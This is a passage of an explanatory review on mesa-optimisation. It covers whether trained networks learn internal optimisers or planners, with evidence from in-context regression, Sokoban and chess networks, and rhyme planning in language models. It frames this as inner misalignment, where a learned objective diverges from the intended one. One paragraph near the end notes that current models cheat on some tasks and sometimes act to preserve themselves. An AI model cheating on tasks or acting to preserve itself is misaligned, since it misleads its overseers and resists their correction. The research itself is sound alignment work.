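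The objection about zeros is weaker than it looks, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, as von Oswald and colleagues had already pointed out. Shen's team measured the matrices separately, but two matrices without any zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros. For the same reason, many different parameter settings can carry out the same step, so a network could keep the ability while its parameters changed.

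Their second objection is that language models give different answers when the examples in a prompt are reordered, whereas a gradient step adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten orders. Its output varied more than when they trained it further on those examples, even with versions of gradient descent whose results can depend on order.

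The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work that offers a partial reply. Because each position in a chatbot can read only earlier ones, the construction becomes online gradient descent, which updates after each example and may never reach the best answer. Suppose the second example is (2, 6), so that no single weight fits both examples. Online gradient descent ends at w = 1.32 if it processes (1, 2) first and at 1.28 if it processes (2, 6) first. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out only the version that processes all the examples together. Why language models are so much more sensitive to order than online gradient descent remains unexplained.

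Shen's team also compared prompting with fine-tuning by either putting a few labelled texts in LLaMA-7B's prompt or fine-tuning it on the same texts, then looking at the ten tokens to which it gave the highest probability. These tokens matched less closely between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. On sorting news articles by topic, fine-tuning on 8 examples gave 42% accuracy and fine-tuning on 512 gave 69%. The model needed far fewer examples in its prompt to do about as well. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may use the examples to identify a familiar task and then draw on what it has already learned.

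However, fine-tuning changes the language model itself, while the regression studies describe gradient steps on a much smaller model that exists only in the network's activations. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, point out that the two literatures use "gradient descent" in these different senses. They challenge an earlier claim by Dai and co-authors that prompting a language model has much the same effect on it as fine-tuning. They found that untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored at least as high as trained ones on a measure of how similar the two effects are. Two unrelated random changes could also score 0.25 on the original version of the measure.

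Deutch's team find little evidence for Dai's claim but don't extend this finding to the regression studies. Shen's team tried to test the smaller claim by fine-tuning a single matrix in one layer. They acknowledge that they couldn't test every part of the network that might hold the inner model, and call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

Recent tests cast doubt on the gradient-descent account even for regression. A general-purpose solver should work on data unlike anything in training, but not every failure to do so is evidence against the account. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) shows that a linear attention transformer performs poorly on a new distribution of inputs, but so does gradient descent with a fixed step size.

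Changing only the answers is a more revealing test. If we double the answers in the earlier example, to (1, 4) and (2, 8), one gradient step predicts 6, which is double the old prediction and still half of the correct answer. Larger answers therefore shouldn't increase the relative error with gradient descent. The single linear layer from 2022 performed as well as gradient descent when the researchers scaled the answers this way.

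Full transformers do not seem to learn from examples in the prompt by running gradient descent. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. When the researchers changed the distribution of the answers, its accuracy fell much more than gradient descent's. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar drop in accuracy on a non-linear task, both when the answers were rescaled and when the inputs covered a wider range.

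Papers from 2026 describe the question as unsettled. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a study in which transformers trained for least squares failed on new kinds of prompt, in a pattern that looked more like memorisation of the training distribution than a general algorithm. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) mentions work in which inputs designed to fool one transformer often failed to fool classical algorithms, or even another transformer trained from a different random start.

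The results are consistent with each other if deep transformers learn to approximate a solver, and the approximation is accurate only near their training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, takes the similar view that a model may learn an optimiser, but its training distribution shapes the algorithm it learns. In Millidge's terms, such a network is partly a direct optimiser and partly an amortised one.

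### Building the optimiser in

Programmers can also write the solver into the network. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) does this with a layer that replaces attention. At each position, the layer finds the linear map that predicts all the values so far from their keys with the least squared error, and applies that map to the query. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, one such layer would return the full answer of 6, apart from the small effect of a penalty on large weights. The layer uses a standard iterative method, conjugate gradients, and can stop when its solution is accurate enough, so some texts need more steps than others. If it takes no steps, it reduces to a form of linear attention.

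The researchers trained MesaNets with up to a billion parameters on ordinary text. These predicted new text better than other recurrent networks, which read the input in order and keep a fixed-size memory. Transformers were still better at recalling details from the context.

A MesaNet's designers wrote its optimiser, as AlphaGo's designers wrote its search, so we don't need probes to find the optimiser. The MesaNet's designers also chose the form of the objective. Training determines only the keys and values that the optimiser works on.

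An equivalence between attention and gradient descent can be read in either direction, however, and the mathematics alone doesn't favour either reading. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known result in the other direction, that any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as linear attention over a stored record of its training. For example, the model with w = 1 is equivalent to a memory that holds the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and weights their answers by how well each key matches the query. If one attention layer counts as an optimiser because it matches a gradient step, a fixed linear layer should count as a memory search because it matches attention.

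### Two uses of "mesa-optimisation"

Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) call the learned procedure a mesa-optimiser and present their networks as a "concrete toy model" of what Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory. The term partly fits, since the candidates are settings of the inner model's weights, the criterion is squared error over the prompt, and training produced the procedure although no one designed it.

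It is less clear whether the networks meet the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. A single attention layer never computes the squared error, which appears only in our derivation, and never compares two settings of w. MesaNet fits the definition better because its solver can check how close it is to a solution, but its designers supplied the optimiser.

Even if we count all of these systems as optimisers, they differ from the maze network that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, which learned to seek red things instead of doors.

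| | In-context regression | Maze network |
|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | Weights of a small inner model | Its planned route |
| What it scores | Fit to examples already in the prompt | Whether the route ends at something red |
| What success brings about | A more accurate prediction | Arrival at a red object |

In von Oswald's 2023 networks, the inner objective can differ from the one a user wants. The researchers gave networks trained on sequences some regression examples in the order input, answer, input, answer. The networks had learned to pair every item with the next one, so they fitted a rule from each input to its answer, as intended, but also from each answer to the next, unrelated input. Their predictions got worse at first, then improved more slowly than they should have. This mismatch only made the predictions less accurate, whereas the one in the maze sends the system competently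 towards the wrong object.

The difference comes from what each procedure can change to score better. The examples are fixed by the time the attention layer processes them, so it can reduce the error only by adjusting its inner model. Nothing in the procedure described here selects outputs to make later text easier to predict, although a chatbot's output does become part of its later input and repetitive output would have that effect. The procedure therefore has an objective in the mathematical sense but no goal about the world.

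The same procedure could still be useful to a system that has such a goal. For example, a warehouse robot that plans its routes could use it to learn in context how each move changes its position.

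## Do game-playing networks plan internally?

Unlike in-context regression, playing a game involves choosing actions that change the situation for the next choice. If a game-playing network searched internally, it would search through moves and their consequences.

Games also make a search easier to detect. The rules are simple, and many puzzles have a single best solution that researchers can compute in advance, so they know which future moves to look for in the network's internal signals. They can also choose networks built without a planner, so that any planning they find was learned in training.

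### The Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The training reward is 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and −0.1 for every step.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and co-authors introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a network that learned to play this game well. Its training was model-free, which means that the policy was adjusted directly and the network had no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions. The usual version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Small patterns of weights, called kernels, update each number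 from the numbers on the same square and its neighbours. The network keeps these grids from one move to the next, so it can continue a computation over several moves.

The DRC behaves like a planner. In Sokoban it rivals MuZero, a program that combines a learned world model with a hand-coded search. Its solve rate also rises by 4.7% when it processes the opening position ten times before moving. But a large set of learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour.

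In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside a DRC. They say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. An agent can meet this definition without an explicit world model, as long as it predicts consequences in some other way.

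The researchers first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

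In the drawings, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, several at a time. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one that worked then replaced it. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves, the arrows predicted its later behaviour more accurately. We would expect these results from a search that improves its plan in stages, though Bush and colleagues present the drawings as qualitative evidence.

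The arrows might still have had no influence on the moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the probes' signal for "never" to the network's activations along the short route, and the signal for the correct direction at the start of the long one. A trial succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | Same, with random signals | Box takes the long route | Same, with random signals |
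|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random signals worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between signals, so some of the effect may come from merely disturbing the network. But the probes' signals did much better, and the drawings show the network forming a new plan after the change.

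### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a DRC's plan and also explained how the network constructs it. They examined all 96 channels of another trained DRC and could read much of the plan without probes. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the player will push a box on that square to the right. Fifty-nine of the channels, which the researchers call path channels, hold future movements of the boxes or the player. The other 37 mainly mark targets, hold the next move or have no clear meaning.

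If the path channels store the plan, the network's solve rate should fall when it can't carry them over from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing this information from the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because the path group was larger, they repeated the test with 37 path channels picked at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

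They also tried to make the network take a different next step by changing the channels.

| What the researchers changed | Steps successfully redirected |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement signal from a probe | 82.5% |
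| Player-movement signal from a probe | 20.7% |

The first two rows are not evidence of planning, because a network with no plan would also need to represent its next move. The box-movement channels are more relevant to planning, since they hold moves that may be many steps away. The player-movement channels score lower partly because they affect the next step only when the player isn't pushing a box. The probes did worse than the channels because they also drew on signals that accompany the plan but don't produce the move. These scores aren't comparable with those of Bush's team, who required the network to finish a whole level by a different route.

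A route grows through the kernels between the path channels. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a clear corridor and the target is on square 7, so the player must push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. In a simplified version of the network, the kernels that take the board as input first raise the "push right" numbers on square 1 and on square 6, next to the target. One kernel then copies high numbers one square to the right, and another copies them one square to the left. After one update, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 have high numbers. The whole route is complete after two updates, whereas growth from the box alone would have taken five.

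These kernels contain part of a world model, because they encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. Other kernels let a route turn, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels. The kernels that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it, weakening the steps that led to the obstacle. In one level, a route growing back from the target reached a fork, continued straight, turned and ran into a wall. Negative numbers then spread back to the fork, where a turn in another direction became stronger and led to the box. When the researchers made the number at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

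They repeated this test on squares from 512 levels where part of a plan had just faded beside a negative number. Making the number positive kept that part from fading 85.1% of the time in channels that hold distant moves, and 48.9% of the time in channels that hold moves up to about ten steps ahead. In the second group, negative numbers also have other uses, such as suppressing rival routes.

When two routes from a box are open, the channels for the two directions suppress each other on the box's square. A small difference in strength therefore grows until only one direction is active. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

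This account also predicts that the DRC will fail on long routes, because its path numbers fade as a route gets longer. The DRC learned on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls. On a zigzag level that can be made any size, it fails on boards larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 let it solve the same kind of level up to 25 by 25. But Taufeeque and colleagues can't say when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes a plan. They found the same main mechanisms in four more DRCs trained from different random starting points.

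### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for something similar in a network built to win at chess. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that combines a transformer with a tree search. The researchers removed the tree search and studied only the policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability to each legal move. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of signals for each of the board's 64 squares.

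"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether Leela, a chess network, considers future moves. The researchers didn't expect it to look ahead in every position, so they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should be using information about h4 when it chooses the knight move, even though the rook can't give mate there yet.

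To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the signals for one square from the changed board into the run on the original. At the tenth layer, doing this for the square where the player's second move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any of 61 other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%.

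They then traced how the information reaches the first move. In the twelfth layer, one attention head often carries it from the square of the player's second move to that of the first. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

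Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how far this look-ahead extends. Counting both players' moves, he found signs in the network of the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves. Its accuracy for the seventh was low, but still higher than on an untrained network.

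Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the signals for a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is better evidence of search than a single predicted line, because it suggests that Leela represents alternatives and that their consequences affect its choice. But the heads that mattered depended on the type of position, such as whether it led to checkmate or whether the opponent captured on a particular square. A collection of learned patterns could also produce these results, and Cruz says he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

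### Solutions that the network discards

A network can compute the right move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read off the move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some layer but not at the end. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

Look-ahead seems to work normally in these puzzles. The squares of future moves still had unusually large effects, and cutting the connection Jenner's team had found still made the correct move less likely. But 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favour safe moves. When the researchers altered the signals so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change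 raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network then failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

Leela has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the discarded solutions, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move Leela chose. The network therefore computes an evaluation that ranks the correct move higher, but its choice of move doesn't follow that evaluation. The training objective doesn't explain these errors either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average.

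Leela's policy network learns from the results of a tree search, by predicting which moves the search would favour. The DRC learns only from rewards, with no search in its training.

### Strong chess without a written search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the idea of learning from a search further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They collected 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to estimate by search the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict about 15 billion of these estimates. To play, their program uses the transformer to predict the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction, without exploring the opponent's replies.

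The largest transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. The researchers also ran a tournament between programs, which they rated on a different scale.

| Program | Written search while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
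| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorisation can't explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data. The transformer generalises well, and in Millidge's terms it is an amortised optimiser. But it doesn't fully match the search it learned from. It is rated 412 Elo points below Stockfish, which corresponds to scoring about 9 points in 100 games against it.

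Ruoss and colleagues claim only that their program uses no explicit search, so the transformer could still search internally. Leela's policy network also plays without explicit search, yet researchers found that it represents future moves. Strong play without hand-coded search is therefore little evidence about whether a network has learned to search.

### Which parts of a search are there?

By the 2019 definition, an optimiser evaluates candidates and selects among them using an objective that it explicitly represents. The evidence for each of these parts varies a good deal between the three networks.

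| | Sokoban DRC | Leela's policy network | Transformer trained on Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Found: several routes at once | Partly found: two lines of play in selected puzzles | Legal moves, listed by the surrounding program |
| Evaluation | Found in part: blocked routes weaken | Inferred: later moves affect the choice, but nobody has shown how they are scored | Predicted chance of winning; how the network computes it is unknown |
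| Selection | Found: routes suppress each other | Partly found, but later layers can override the result | Highest prediction, chosen by the surrounding program |
| Explicit objective | Inferred from how the routes compete | Not found | Supplied by the designers as a training target |

With the transformer too, whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on where we draw its boundary. The program around the transformer compares moves by an explicit score, so the two together could count as an optimiser on a literal reading of the definition. But programmers wrote that comparison, and it looks only one move ahead, so it doesn't show that training produced a mesa-optimiser.

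Taufeeque and colleagues make the strongest claim about the DRC, which is that their work settles "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They contrast it with transformers that do in-context regression, which they don't consider agentic. The evidence that the DRC finds and compares routes is very good, and much of it comes from changing the network rather than only reading its signals. Unlike the graph-searching transformers of Saparov's team, the DRC also doesn't receive its goal with each problem. Its input shows where the targets are but doesn't include an instruction to put boxes on them, so that aim must come from its training.

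It is less certain that the DRC explicitly represents an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the path numbers as similar to a value function, which estimates how good each action is. Targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the stronger route. But the same numbers also make up the route. The researchers haven't found a separate function that scores a finished route, so whether the objective is explicit depends on how strictly we define "explicit".

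If the numbers are an objective, it differs slightly from the one in the reward. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the network should favour short routes. It usually takes them, but only because a short route tends to join up sooner. The researchers tested this by planting two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one, although the six extra pushes alone reduce the reward by 0.6. This difference is harmless and appeared only when the researchers altered the network's memory, whereas the maze and CoinRun agents competently went to the wrong place.

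### How far the result extends

Bush and colleagues write that whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment remains unanswered". They report some evidence beyond the standard DRC, including evidence that a DRC plans in a simple version of Pac-Man and that a network without the DRC's repeated processing plans in Sokoban.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the same kind of probes to recurrent Sokoban networks with one, two, four or eight layers. The shallower networks appeared to plan less in each update but to continue planning over later moves, and they solved almost as many levels as the deeper ones. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. Without web access, the teams recovered an average of 75.8% of the 2025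 study's findings. They did best at finding signals that predict future moves, but missed that the network plans in both directions. This isn't an independent replication, because Chung co-wrote the 2025 study and the agents' language models may have been trained on its results.

The design of the DRC suits this kind of planning unusually well. Its channels have the same layout as the board, it applies the same kernels to every square, and a plan can spread from square to square, as a box moves. Leela's transformer also keeps separate signals for each square. In other tasks, a network may have no ready-made place for each step of a plan, and would have to learn where to store the plan as well as how to improve it.

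## Do language models plan or search?

A Sokoban network can lay out a plan on its copy of the board, but a language model has no board. It writes text one token at a time, using one forward pass (a single run of the network over the text so far) for each token.

Search could happen within a single forward pass, as it does in the small transformers that Saparov's team trained to search graphs. It could also extend over the many passes that generate a text, because later passes can use activations from earlier ones through attention. Or it could happen outside the network, in reasoning that the model writes before it answers or in software that runs the model repeatedly.

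### What next-word training rewards

Language models first learn to predict the next token of existing text. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 80% of sentences that begin "Someone who handles financial records is" continue with "an", because "accountant" follows, and 20% with "a".

| Model | Probability it gives to "an" | Average loss |
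|---|---|---|
| Knows only that "a" is the commoner article | 20% | 1.33 |
| Looks up how often each article followed these words | 80% | 0.50 |
| Represents "accountant" and picks the article to fit | 80% | 0.50 |

Information about the coming noun lowers the loss, so training selects for it, but this doesn't favour either of the last two models over the other. The stored counts would be useless for a sentence nobody has written before, so training would tend to select for something more general. As with the chess and graph networks, this need not be a search.

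Looking ahead can help a network predict some text. A poet chooses the middle of a line with the rhyme in mind, so a network that guesses the rhyme can predict the middle better. Next-word training can therefore favour planning, but doesn't guarantee it. It also doesn't guarantee that a model will write out comparisons of options, which it learns to do only if its training text contains them or later training rewards them. Programmers add the software around the model after training.

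### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Haiku's second line compared his hunger to "a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

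Single neurons in a language model usually have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, in which 30 million units called features approximate what the neurons do. Few features are active on any one input, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyming sound. The researchers traced which features had raised or lowered the activity of others leading up to the word "rabbit". They then tested the resulting hypotheses about Haiku by changing the corresponding signals in Haiku itself.

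At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the preceding words to suit it. The "rabbit" features had promoted the word "like", which introduces the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers injected a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "green". This worked at the line break but not at the other tokens they tried. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end its line with that word 70% of the time.

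This is good evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a word in advance and writes towards it. The candidate words form during the pass at the line break, and later passes use them. But it is weaker evidence of search in the 2019 sense, because nobody has shown that Haiku works out a line for each of the two candidates and compares them. The sound of "grab it" may activate one word more strongly than the other.

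The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their replacement model missed some of these features, or Haiku doesn't always plan. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that other researchers can't reproduce the work because Haiku's parameters aren't public.

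### Planning in open models

Researchers have since tested models with public parameters, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that represented a later word and whose suppression both removed that word and changed the words leading up to it. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word, so Gemma seems to have improvised.

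The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python indexes as 1. A feature for that "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote it. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket early, and the program failed its test. In other tasks, and sometimes at the next token of the same task, the model improvised.

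Maar's team concluded that planning occurs in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations at the end of a new first line. This usually changed the rhyme of the second line, and often the words before it. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

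The findings conflict partly because the teams counted different things as a plan. Nainani's team looked for a particular word, whereas Maar's team looked for a rhyming sound. A model could store the sound early and select the word late.

Where researchers make the change also matters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table gives results for some of their 14 models.

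| Model | Rhyme switched by copying at the last word | Rhyme switched by copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Copying at the last word is almost the same as changing that word in the prompt, so it shows that the model needs information about what to rhyme with, which would also be true if it improvised. The line break has no sound of its own, so the network must have worked out any rhyme information there or moved it there in advance. Of the models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information, which moves from the last word to the line break at about the 30th of 62 layers, mostly through five attention heads. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar's team also found that changes at the line break were clearly effective only in Gemma-3-27B and in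 Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, including the two models that did not use it. A successful probe is therefore not evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make the same point with a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's future output even though the model has no plan.

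### Preparing for the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study) say a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning, and also to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. Writing "like" to prepare for "rabbit" in "like a starving rabbit" is an example of backward planning.

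The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on couplets. The larger ones rhymed by a method that needs little foresight, starting the second line without a definite ending. As the end of that line approaches, features that detect it direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, and the model retrieves the sound to match. When the researchers substituted another sound there, the larger models often produced the new rhyme, so the forward part of planning was present. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't fit it any better than those in the original second line did.

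Maar's team, by contrast, found backward planning. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. It produced the planned rhyme more often than chance. This test is easier to pass because the line only has to make its own rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen required the line to suit the new rhyme better than a line written for a different one did, and their intervention may have been strong enough to hide a small benefit.

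On simpler tasks, planning grew with scale. For the sentence about financial records, the two smallest Qwen models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. In that model, features for "accountant" activated others that promote "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them by five often helped where a model had failed. Models of 4 and 8 billion parameters had the same mechanism, but when they made mistakes, fewer of the relevant features were active.

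Size alone isn't enough, since Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did. Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and conclude that models learn planning piece by piece, starting with common and simple cases. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning beyond those cases. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still continues with "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output would expose it to such mistakes, so it might encourage planning more.

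### How far ahead?

Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text to predict the word a model would write several tokens later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. But the probes could predict the rhyme in couplets, which was about eight tokens away on average, so what a model represents depends on what the task requires.

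Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They compressed a model's activations into a small set of codes, then measured how much information the codes from before an answer carried about the codes from later in it. The early codes carried information about distant tokens in tasks such as finding a path, but mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered. The activations also kept information about correct answers that the model could have given but didn't, which is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a model weighing alternatives. But the researchers measured correlations and changed nothing inside the model, so the alternatives may not have affected its choice.

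The star graphs, in which a network must find the arm that leads to a goal, provide a clearer case of search within one pass. Xu and colleagues found that models could learn to look only a few steps ahead in this task, and they also examined a small transformer's attention. When the transformer succeeded on graphs with three or more arms, its attention was concentrated on the path between the goal and the start, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. When large models failed on graphs deeper than those in their training, they usually named a point on the correct arm but not the first one, as if they had traced the path backwards and run out of steps before reaching it.

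### The lookup-table view

Some people think planning of this kind is marginal, and that a language model is mainly an enormous store of simple responses. In *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, an essay posted in March 2026, the author says that in 2019 they would have expected systems as capable as those of 2026 to be nearly uncontrollable optimisers that pursue their goals ruthlessly. Current models don't seem to be like that. They cheat on some tasks and have sometimes acted to preserve themselves, but the author thinks this looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

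The proposed explanation is that a model contains a vast number of small circuits, each doing a limited job and producing output that others can use. The circuits are shallow because a forward pass allows a limited number of operations in sequence. For example, GPT-3 often has to add up 12,288 numbers. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes 14 rounds, since 2¹⁴ is the first power of two above 12,288. Every layer contains several such operations, and the number of layers is fixed. On this view, training does the optimisation in advance, much as in Millidge's amortised optimisation, and the trained model mostly selects a suitable circuit.

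The author is optimistic, with many reservations, that developers could make a model safe by finding and correcting its bad circuits one by one, because circuits this simple can hardly scheme. The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion of them, but calls this extremely speculative.

One objection in the comments is that people also have a small short-term memory and rely on simple heuristics, yet still pursue goals. The author answers that a person can hold a good deal in mind while reasoning, whereas a model has to pass on its progress one token at a time, at about ten bits per token. Other commenters reply that later passes in a transformer can read the internal activations of earlier passes as well as the tokens they produced, so much more than ten bits gets through. The rhyming results support this reply, because Haiku and Gemma-3-27B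 both use information from the line break that isn't in any word they have written. The transfer is still limited, because information can only move from earlier layers to later ones.

Another commenter points out that simple parts can combine into any program, as logic gates make up a computer. Correcting each circuit separately might therefore not correct the behaviour of the whole. Another difficulty is that a shallow computation can itself be a search, as in the six-layer transformers that searched graphs.

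*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) holds that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, the rarity of a task should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. One of the paper's examples of a rare task is chess with slightly altered rules. The prediction is testable, but the test wouldn't distinguish a lookup table from a search, because a conventional chess program searches and would also fail at the altered game if it had the usual rules built in. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects to saying that models are "just" lookup tables. The word suggests that models can only memorise, but there is evidence that they learn general algorithms and represent features of the world.

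The essay's author concedes that written reasoning is the "obvious wrinkle" in the theory. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering can carry out far more steps in sequence than one pass allows, and the author thinks this may make the whole argument moot.

### Search in writing

Suppose a courier asks a reasoning model for the quickest way across a city. Before answering, the model writes that the bridge takes 14 minutes, the tunnel 11 and the ring road 12, so the tunnel is best. It has generated candidates, compared them by a stated criterion and chosen one. Whether this is internal search by the 2019 definition depends on what we count as the system.

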